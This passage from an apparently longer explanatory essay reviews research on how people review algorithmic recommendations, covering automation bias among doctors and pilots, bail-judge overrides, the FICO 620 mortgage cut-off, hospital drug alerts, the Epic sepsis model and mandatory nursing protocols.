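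Some pilots seem to believe they have checked when they haven't. In another simulator study, by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that she looked at the file. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the study. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful to begin with.

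### Doctors who get wrong advice from an AI

Many reviewers of AI output are professionals who know their field well and might be expected to catch more than students do. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model, now old). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

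Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a marking scheme that covered their diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps. Those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the loss on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes people who never saw the errors.

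Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. The objection seems right as a criticism of the trial's design. A doctor who got a mislabelled blood test, or bad advice from a senior colleague, would also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. To find a bias specific to automation, the trial would have needed another group that got the same errors from a human source.

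The trial also had no group without advice, so its results don't show whether the bad advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. A study of AI for medical images did include that comparison. Clinicians' accuracy fell below their baseline, to 61.7%, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

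But an organisation that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes may not care much whether they would also have missed a colleague's. These doctors could ignore the advice and had trained to criticise it, yet many of the planted errors still ended up in their answers.

A stricter test gives reviewers evidence that the AI is wrong and checks whether they learn from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments of this kind with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

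In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The recovery rates partly explain this mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients recovered and 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A doctor who only compared recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. Doctors had created this apparent evidence by following the label, much as refusals could justify more Red ratings in the British visa tool. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients.

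In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, recoveries could not mislead anyone in this way. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so both groups did equally well. Doctors still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Nobody could have blamed these doctors, since the patients didn't exist. But Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have had good reason to defer. Doctors learn to trust established protocols over what they see in a few dozen patients, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had tested the AI. That could justify many of their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings of a drug they had just watched fail.

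It is also unclear how much the AI mattered. Doctors who thought more highly of AI did not follow the labels noticeably more. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not stress that the labels came from AI. People may trust a label on a patient wherever it comes from.

### A recommendation that told judges nothing new

Nobody's career was at risk in these experiments, but a judge who releases a defendant may have to answer for that decision publicly if the defendant then commits a violent crime.

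In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues examined over 10,000 court records from Broward County, Florida, from before and after judges there began to see scores from the risk tool COMPAS. People with low scores became much less likely to be locked up than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores became much more likely. The judges may have responded because they learned something about risk from the scores, or because the scores protected them from blame. This kind of before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

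Kentucky's 2011 law helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk level behind it. Judges could already hear the risk level when the law added a recommendation of no money bail, or lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. They could override it by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright points out that the recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so it added no information about the defendant. If judges used the tool only to predict who would miss court or get arrested again, the recommendation should not have changed their bail decisions.

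She tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Her first method, differences-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so a change in their bail would reflect whatever else was happening in Kentucky's courts. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half, while high-risk defendants saw no similar increase.

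Her other method, differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at defendants near the cut-off. Those with 13 points got the recommendation, while those with 14 did not. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gap was not due to the recommendation, because the risk label also changed at the cut-off and defendants just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

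The law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have begun to use the level and the recommendation at the same time. To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the cut-off between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Scoring just below that cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. She infers that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

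In the other 20%, her 6.2 points include the label's effect as well as the recommendation's. If *L* is the full effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*. The 6.5-point gap before the law consisted of 80% of *L* plus whatever the felony convictions contributed, so *L* can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which means it increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

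Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the figures in this calculation are noisy. But she found a similar result for people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to know that such people are low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

She favors the explanation that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed it can blame the legislature. In New York, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Going against a tool can expose an official to more blame. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the calls were partly a response to the bail being inconsistent with the risk assessment.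 McLaughlin and Spiess model the same idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They treat the recommendation as a default that judges are worse off for departing from, so it can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

The Kentucky data are hard to explain if judges were responding only to new information about risk. But the data do not measure blame, and judges may have had other reasons to follow the score. Some may have thought the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk to accept. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing. Comparing judges about to face an election with judges who had just won one might help separate these explanations, since blame should matter more to the first group.

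Albright cites two other studies in which recommendations seemed to affect decisions. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Research on sentencing guidelines examined cases where the recommended sentence had been miscalculated. The actual sentences moved in the direction of the error, either because judges may have wanted protection from blame or because they may not have checked the calculation.

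Although the tool's recommendation changed thousands of decisions, Kentucky's judges often overruled it. After the law took effect, they still set money bail for about half of the defendants whom the tool recommended for lenient bail.

### When agreeing is the best a reviewer can do

Suppose a score is right about 90% of loan applicants, an officer working alone is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 260. The score is right in 180 of these and the officer in 80. If she always backs her own judgement, the lender gets 800 decisions right, instead of the 900 it would get by following the score. If she can't tell which 80 cases she has right, she does best by following the score every time, which makes her override rate zero even if she reads every file carefully.

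The reviewer can improve on the score only if she has some sense of when she is right. Suppose she feels sure in 50 of the 260 disagreements and is right in 40 of those. If she overrides the score only in those 50 cases, she corrects 40 mistakes and adds 10, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 930.

According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argued from data in medicine and other fields that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. On that view, people who review a very good system follow it too little. Reviewers can certainly make that mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found clinicians who distrusted the AI or dismissed its alerts, although it also counts 10 studies that describe over-reliance or related biases.

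An accurate score can also lead reviewers to check less carefully. If a file takes ten minutes to check and the score is wrong about one file in 100, the officer has to read for almost 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. She will probably start to skim. Skimming makes little difference while the score stays accurate, but if the score gets worse, she will no longer be reading closely enough to notice.

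### Do overrides help?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States to find out whether real reviewers resemble the officer who knows when she is right. The judges saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

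Fear of blame doesn't easily explain why judges overruled recommendations to detain so often. A judge who releases someone against such a recommendation takes the kind of risk that got the Milwaukee prosecutor into trouble, yet these judges released most of the people the tool recommended detaining. The tool did have some influence on them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, though the risk score also rose at that point.

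These overrides are difficult to evaluate because a strict judge releases only the safest defendants, who will usually behave better than those a lenient judge releases. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them miss court or get arrested again. If only 120 of the 800 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have done so, her disagreements with it led to 20 more cases of misconduct.

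The judge detained some of the algorithm's 800, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many people like those whom strict judges detained. The researchers tracked how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges among defendants at or below a given score, then extended the trend to estimate what would happen if the court released all of them.

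By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The skilled judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants, so the override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence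 while on release. Fear of blame could explain that too, in which case it causes bad overrides as well as too much agreement with the score.

The 90% figure depends heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. If one assumes the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in several ways and when they looked at different kinds of misconduct, which is reassuring. But the judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had time to question the defendant might add more. A ban on overrides would also stop the 10% of judges whose overrides help.

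Parole officers in Georgia seem to follow recommendations less readily than these judges. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole there from 2013 to 2015. A score from 1 to 10 produces a recommendation of standard, high or specialised supervision, and the officer can choose another level. Among 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cut-off, officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of cases. They gave 1,254 people stricter supervision than recommended and 941 people lighter supervision.

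Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, 63% of those whose officers chose lighter supervision, and 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. After adjusting for differences in background, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less reoffending, and found no significant change for lenient ones. They suggest that officers can sometimes identify factors that the algorithm misses.

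The evidence for this is weaker than in the bail study, because the officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell, one of whom works for the agency that supervises the parolees, argue that this selection probably hides part of the benefit, since officers picked people with more violence in their records for stricter supervision. But those people were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for drug and property offences, and fewer felony arrests overall. These traits usually go with less reoffending, so the group might have done better under any level of supervision.

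The lenient overrides may be better evidence of the officers' good judgment. If stricter supervision helped everyone equally, giving 941 people less of it than the algorithm recommended should have raised their reoffending, but there was no detectable increase. The officers may have known who needed supervision and who could manage without it, but the same figures would appear if the extra supervision did very little and officers had given it to people who were less likely to reoffend anyway. The agency could test which explanation is right by randomly choosing the supervision level for some of the parolees whose level officers wanted to change.

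## How did a guideline on credit scores become a cut-off?

Kentucky's judges got their recommendation from a state law, but many separate US mortgage lenders came to treat applicants with credit scores below 620 differently without any law telling them to. The number came from two large buyers of mortgages, which at first asked lenders only to look more closely at applicants below it, not to refuse them.

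The score is the FICO score, which software from the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates from a person's borrowing history. It ranks people by their chance of missing a payment, or worse, in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. They buy home loans from lenders and make none themselves. They bundle most of these loans and sell investors a claim on the payments, a practice called securitisation.

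### What the letters asked for

Freddie Mac wrote to lenders about FICO scores in 1995, and Fannie Mae did so in 1995 and 1997. Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* quotes the letters at length. Freddie Mac asked for a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" below 620. It also told lenders to treat a score below 620 as "a strong indication" that the borrower was not willing enough to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. So Freddie Mac asked for a review but encouraged refusal, a bit like a Red rating in the British visa tool.

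Fannie Mae's 1997 letter was less strict. It put applicants below 620 at "very high" risk, but it let the underwriter (the employee who assesses the loan) approve them if other facts made up for the score. It also said, "We do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score".

Lenders seem to have taken 620 as a minimum anyway. In a 1998 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Community Investments*, Henry Cassidy and Robert Englestad wrote that Freddie Mac had "repeatedly advised lenders" that 620 was not an absolute threshold, and that Fannie Mae constantly told them it would buy loans with scores below 620. The need to keep repeating this suggests that lenders did not believe it.

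One statistic may have helped turn the guideline into a cut-off. Fannie Mae told lenders in 1995 that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Loans below 620 typically made up about 1% of a portfolio, according to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*. Most of these borrowers could still repay, even though the statistic seems to support refusing them all. For example, if a lender has 10,000 loans and 40 defaults, 20 of them among the 100 borrowers below 620, the other 80 of those 100 borrowers repay.

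### How lenders came to follow the number

A lender that approved someone with a score of 610 also took on a risk. American Banker's *Agencies* reported in 1995 that Freddie Mac had begun to review more of the low-scoring loans it bought. If the borrower defaulted, the lender might have to explain the loan or buy it back, but nobody would ask about a loan it had refused. Bubb and Kaufman point out that lenders' contracts required them to follow the guidelines, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could sue a lender that ignored the guidelines or stop buying its loans.

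The use of 620 spread further in the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae released a program called Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac released one called Loan Prospector. The programs took in the borrower's FICO score, debts and income, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and quickly returned a recommendation. In the underlying calculation, risk changed smoothly with the score, but Freddie Mac executives told Bubb and Kaufman that the programs also had special rules for certain categories of borrower, such as those below 620. As a result, someone with 620 was noticeably more likely to get "approve" than a nearly identical person with 619.

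Both programs could return "approve" or "refer", but not "reject". An "approve" was usually final. After a "refer", an underwriter could ask for more documents or meet the borrower. The software was therefore close to a gate for approved borrowers and advisory for the rest.

But referring an application for manual review cost money. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, put the saving from automated processing at about $1,000 per loan, and a lender lost much of that if a person had to read the file. The lender could instead reject the applicant. Loan records don't show how many people with scores below 620 were rejected after a careful review and how many were rejected without one.

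Lenders used the same programs for loans they meant to keep and loans they meant to sell to other investors. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) looked at the lending rules of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders, which serve riskier borrowers, and found that nearly all of them used 620 as a cut-off. One lender promised on its website to review every loan below 620 a second time, however strong the rest of the application.

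Fair Isaac did not have to change its score for any of this to happen. It even described the guidance correctly, writing that a score below 620 should lead to "further inquiry from the lender". Its customers and their customers turned the number into a rule. (Whether the maker of a score can still count as the one deciding is a legal question, which the EU's top court took up in its SCHUFA judgment.)

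### Safer scores, more defaults

Bubb and Kaufman examined 12.9 million loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and found that the number of loans jumped by about 36% at a credit score of 620. About as many Americans have a score of 619 as 620, and their risks are almost the same, so the number of loans would have risen smoothly through 620 if lenders had treated the score as one piece of evidence among many.

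The default rate also jumped at 620. Within three years, 26.5% of borrowers just above 620 fell at least 61 days behind on payments, compared with 23.2% of those just below. Lenders checked applicants below the line more carefully, so those who got loans were safer than borrowers with slightly better scores.

These figures also give a rough idea of whom the closer checks kept out. For every 100 loans at 619, lenders made about 136 at 620. About 23 of the 100 borrowers at 619 defaulted, compared with 36 of the 136 at 620. If the 36 extra borrowers at 620 account for all 13 extra defaults, the other 23 kept up their payments. So the people lenders screened out below 620 were riskier than the ones they accepted, but nearly two-thirds of those screened out would have paid.

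That estimate assumes that equal numbers applied on each side and that the other 100 borrowers at 620 did no worse than those at 619. Lenders also offered looser terms above the line, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. If so, even more of the excluded people would have repaid their loans. Some people may also have waited to reach 620 before applying, which would inflate the group just above the line. Still, a jump at a cut-off is a sign that auditors can look for, and one of the few ways to estimate a lender's false positives.

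### Did lenders stop checking because they could sell the loans?

Economists argued about this jump because of the financial crisis. Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, about twice as many went to borrowers who scored just above 620 as to those just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted within two years 10% to 25% more often than the average of 5%, an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

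They blamed securitisation. They argued that investors took the number 620 from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and became more willing to buy loans above it. A lender that expects to sell a loan has little reason to investigate things the investor can't see, such as how secure the borrower's job is. The number of loans with full documentation jumped similarly at 600, but defaults showed no significant jump. This fits the explanation, because investors could see more about those borrowers.

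Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders took the cut-off directly from the guidelines, and that using it made sense even for a lender that kept every loan. Suppose a closer review costs $1,000 and identifies half of future defaulters, each of whom would cost the lender $10,000. A review is then worth its cost when the default risk is above 1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or 20%, which is the earlier *r* ÷ *M* rule adjusted for a reviewer who misses half the defaulters.

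Now suppose a score of 620 means a default risk of exactly 20%, and 1,000 people apply at each score. At 620 the lender approves everyone, and 200 (20%) default. At 619 the risk is slightly higher, so the lender reviews everyone, turns away 100 future defaulters and lends to the other 900, of whom 100 (11%) default. The number of loans and the default rate both jump at 620, even though securitisation plays no part in this example.

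The cost of a review explains why a lender would have a cut-off, but not why so many lenders would use the same one. Besides the common software, Bubb and Kaufman suggest that lenders were wary of applicants whom other lenders had rejected. If everyone else reviews applicants below 620, many of those still looking for a loan have already been rejected after a review elsewhere. A lender that approves them without a review gets an unusually risky group. Fannie Mae reportedly copied Freddie Mac's thresholds in 1995 for this reason, after it began to receive loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Bubb and Kaufman doubt that 620 was ideal, since the best cut-off for a review depends on what else the lender knows about the applicant.

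The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sold. Keys and colleagues counted sold loans, and that count can rise simply because lenders made more loans. If a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and 136 at 620 and sells 90% at both scores, it sells 90 and about 122. The count jumps, but the lender is no more likely to get rid of any given loan. Bubb and Kaufman had data on unsold loans too, so they could check the share directly:

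| Loans | Extra loans at 620 | Default rate just below 620, and change at 620 | Share sold just below 620, and change at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size, 2003–07 | 36% | 23.2%, +3.3 points | 93.5%, −0.6 points |
| Too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2003–07 | 84% | 31.2%, +3.4 points | 80.7%, +2.0 points |
| Little documentation, 2003–07 | 54% | 22.4%, +7.9 points | 91.7%, −0.9 points |
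| All, January 2008 to June 2009 | 45% | 13.4%, +0.7 points | 97.4%, +0.2 points |
| Government-backed, January 2008 to June 2009 | 40% | 13.4%, +0.9 points | 99.9%, +0.1 points |

(The default rates for 2008–09 cover only the first 18 months of each loan.)

The government-backed loans are probably the clearest test. Lenders sold virtually all of them, whether the borrower's score was above or below 620, yet still made 40% more loans above that score. By 2008, the private investors whom Keys and colleagues blamed had also almost stopped buying mortgages.

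Bubb and Kaufman then applied their opponents' method to loans that lenders had kept rather than sold. The number of these loans also jumped at 620, by about 41%, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By their opponents' reasoning, this would mean that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

In *620 FICO, Take II*, Keys and colleagues replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans in one market and private investors in another. They argued that only the private investors followed the 620 rule, and only for loans with little documentation, so mixing the markets would hide the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets overlapped, because 18% of the ordinary-size loans had passed between the two kinds of buyer. They also objected to studying only loans with little documentation,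 because how much paperwork a lender demands is part of how carefully it screens.

Some of the reply's own figures fit its argument poorly. At one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman call such a large effect implausible. The change in sales is larger than it looks, because the lender kept under 10% of its loans just below 620, and that share fell by at least a sixth at 620. But it is still hard to see why that would nearly double defaults.

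Keys and colleagues also had evidence from Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending were supposed to make loans harder to sell. The jump in loan numbers shrank while the laws were in full force and came back afterwards. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold did not fall.

Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the better explanation of the 620 rule. Securitisation may still have weakened lenders' checks in other ways, and they say that question remains open. Both sides trace the number to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The letters asked only for closer review, but within about ten years even careful economists like Keys and colleagues were describing 620 as a "minimum threshold" that the two companies had set in the mid-1990s.

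### From a minimum score to a minimum set by a model

The guideline eventually became a minimum. Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, and in December 2009 it raised its minimum from 580 to 620. Its reason, as quoted by HousingWire, was that recent loans below 620 had become seriously delinquent about nine times as often as others. Fannie Mae had once asked underwriters to judge these borrowers individually, but Desktop Underwriter now treated them as ineligible. The change excluded few people. According to the National Association of Realtors, loans below 620 had already fallen to 1% or less of the two companies' business in 2009, when the financial crisis had made lenders cautious.

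Fannie Mae dropped the 620 minimum in Desktop Underwriter for new applications from 16 November 2025, and Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year. Fannie Mae replaced the minimum with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on its own model (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025). Under the old rule, the model did not assess anyone below 620. Now a borrower with a score of 610 and large savings can qualify if the model rates the whole application well enough.

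This threshold may well be fairer, because the model uses more information, including savings, other debts and rent payments. But Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicts a "negligible impact" on the number of approvals. Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as quoted in Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. The new threshold is also harder for applicants to see. Anyone could compare their score with 620, but the model is proprietary and the release notes give no figure for the new standard.

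The change doesn't return the decision to a person either. If the model finds too much risk, Desktop Underwriter gives the result "Refer with Caution". Under Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015), the lender cannot sell that loan to Fannie Mae as a Desktop Underwriter loan. An underwriter may take over in some cases, for example if the credit report contains serious errors or something exceptional damaged the borrower's record.

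But loans that a person underwrites have a minimum score. As of April 2026, Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) set it at 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate ones, with exceptions for some low-income programmes and for borrowers who have no score. Lenders can still make other loans below 620 and keep them or find another buyer. In 1997, Fannie Mae asked underwriters to use good judgement when a borrower scored 610. Now, if the model rejects that borrower, the score is usually too low for an underwriter to approve the loan for sale to Fannie Mae.

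## What happened when clinical predictions were tied to action?

Mortgage lenders turned a request for closer review into a cut-off. Hospitals have long had the opposite problem, with doctors dismissing software warnings about patients. But some hospitals and insurers have also required staff to act on predictions, so that a nurse or case manager needs a good reason, or someone's permission, to do otherwise.

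### Warnings that doctors click away

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may show a warning, for instance about an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can cancel the order or dismiss the warning, often with a click or two. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto et al., 2024) pooled studies of one common type, drug interaction alerts, and put the rate at about 90%.

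The usual explanation is alert fatigue. People who see many alerts that don't matter start to pay less attention to all of them, including the few that do.

Many overrides are correct, though. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that doctors at a large US hospital overrode about 73% of the most common alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. An allergy warning, for example, is no use if the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. But about 40% were not appropriate, so a high override rate, like the loan officer's 0.5%, is a poor guide to the quality of decisions.

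Alert fatigue also makes it harder to choose a cut-off. The earlier formula for a review cut-off, *r* ÷ *M*, gives a very low value here because a missed case can kill a patient, but it assumes that somebody responds to every alert.

Suppose a hospital gets 20 alerts a day at one threshold, 4 of them for patients who are getting worse, and nurses look into 80% of the alerts. On average, they reach 3.2 of those patients. At a lower threshold, the hospital gets 60 alerts a day, 6 of them for patients who are getting worse, but the nurses are so busy that they look into only 40%. They then reach an average of 2.4 of those patients, so the more sensitive alert helps fewer people.

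### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that keeps recalculating a sepsis score for each patient from the data in the record. Epic suggests a range of thresholds, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

The best-known test of the original model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong and colleagues (2021). They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019, with an alert at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's range. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

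Only 843 of the model's 6,971 alerts (12%) were for patients with sepsis, and doctors had already begun treating most of those patients promptly. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received prompt antibiotics, so a doctor who learned to ignore the alerts would usually have been right.

Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, because the model was too poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Given a random patient from each group, it scored the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

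In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined when the model was right. Using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, they got a similar figure of 62%. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered.

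Those results apply to the first version of Epic's model. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it. The new version relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but training on local data makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

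Even a mediocre score can help if somebody has the job of responding to it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) describes a randomised trial of about 600 patients whom Epic's sepsis score had flagged at a Cleveland emergency department. For half of them, the doctors saw the flag and a pharmacist also got a message. These patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The doctors could still decide that a patient didn't have sepsis. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the pharmacist, because the doctors in the comparison group didn't see the flag either.

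### Alerts that nurses have to act on

Some hospitals require nurses to act on an alert unless a doctor cancels it. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes such a rule at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert there flagged a leukaemia patient for sepsis. Leukaemia can produce blood results that look like an infection, and his nurse, Melissa Beebe, was sure the alert was wrong. The protocol required her to draw blood for tests. Nurses could deviate from it with a doctor's approval, but they said they faced discipline if they turned out to be wrong. Beebe drew the blood, and the patient didn't have sepsis.

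The Associated Press reported a more dangerous case in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). In a Nevada emergency room, the computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for an immediate large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, noticed that the patient was on dialysis. Failing kidneys cannot easily remove extra fluid, so the dose could have done serious harm. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol anyway. Hart avoided giving the full dose only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

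A mandatory blood test may well make sense, since it costs little and a delay in treating sepsis can be fatal. But a hospital that ties a large dose of fluid to the same alert makes the mistake described earlier, because it uses a cut-off meant for checking patients to decide on treatment. These accounts come from only two nurses, so they don't show how often such rules cause harm or how many patients they save.

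### A forecast of when a patient will leave

The prediction tool nH Predict concerns when a patient's care ends. Older Americans can get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth manages this care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, began using naviHealth in July 2019 and bought it in 2020.

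The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then predicts the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). A family can use the predicted discharge date to arrange home care or fit a handrail.

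UnitedHealth's fullest account of what happens next is in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stays. A coordinator can approve more days alone but cannot refuse them. If she doubts that Medicare's rules still cover the patient, she passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. Only they can end coverage, and UnitedHealth maintains that they do so without relying on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesperson had earlier called the predicted lengths of stay "estimates only", as KFF Health News reported in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

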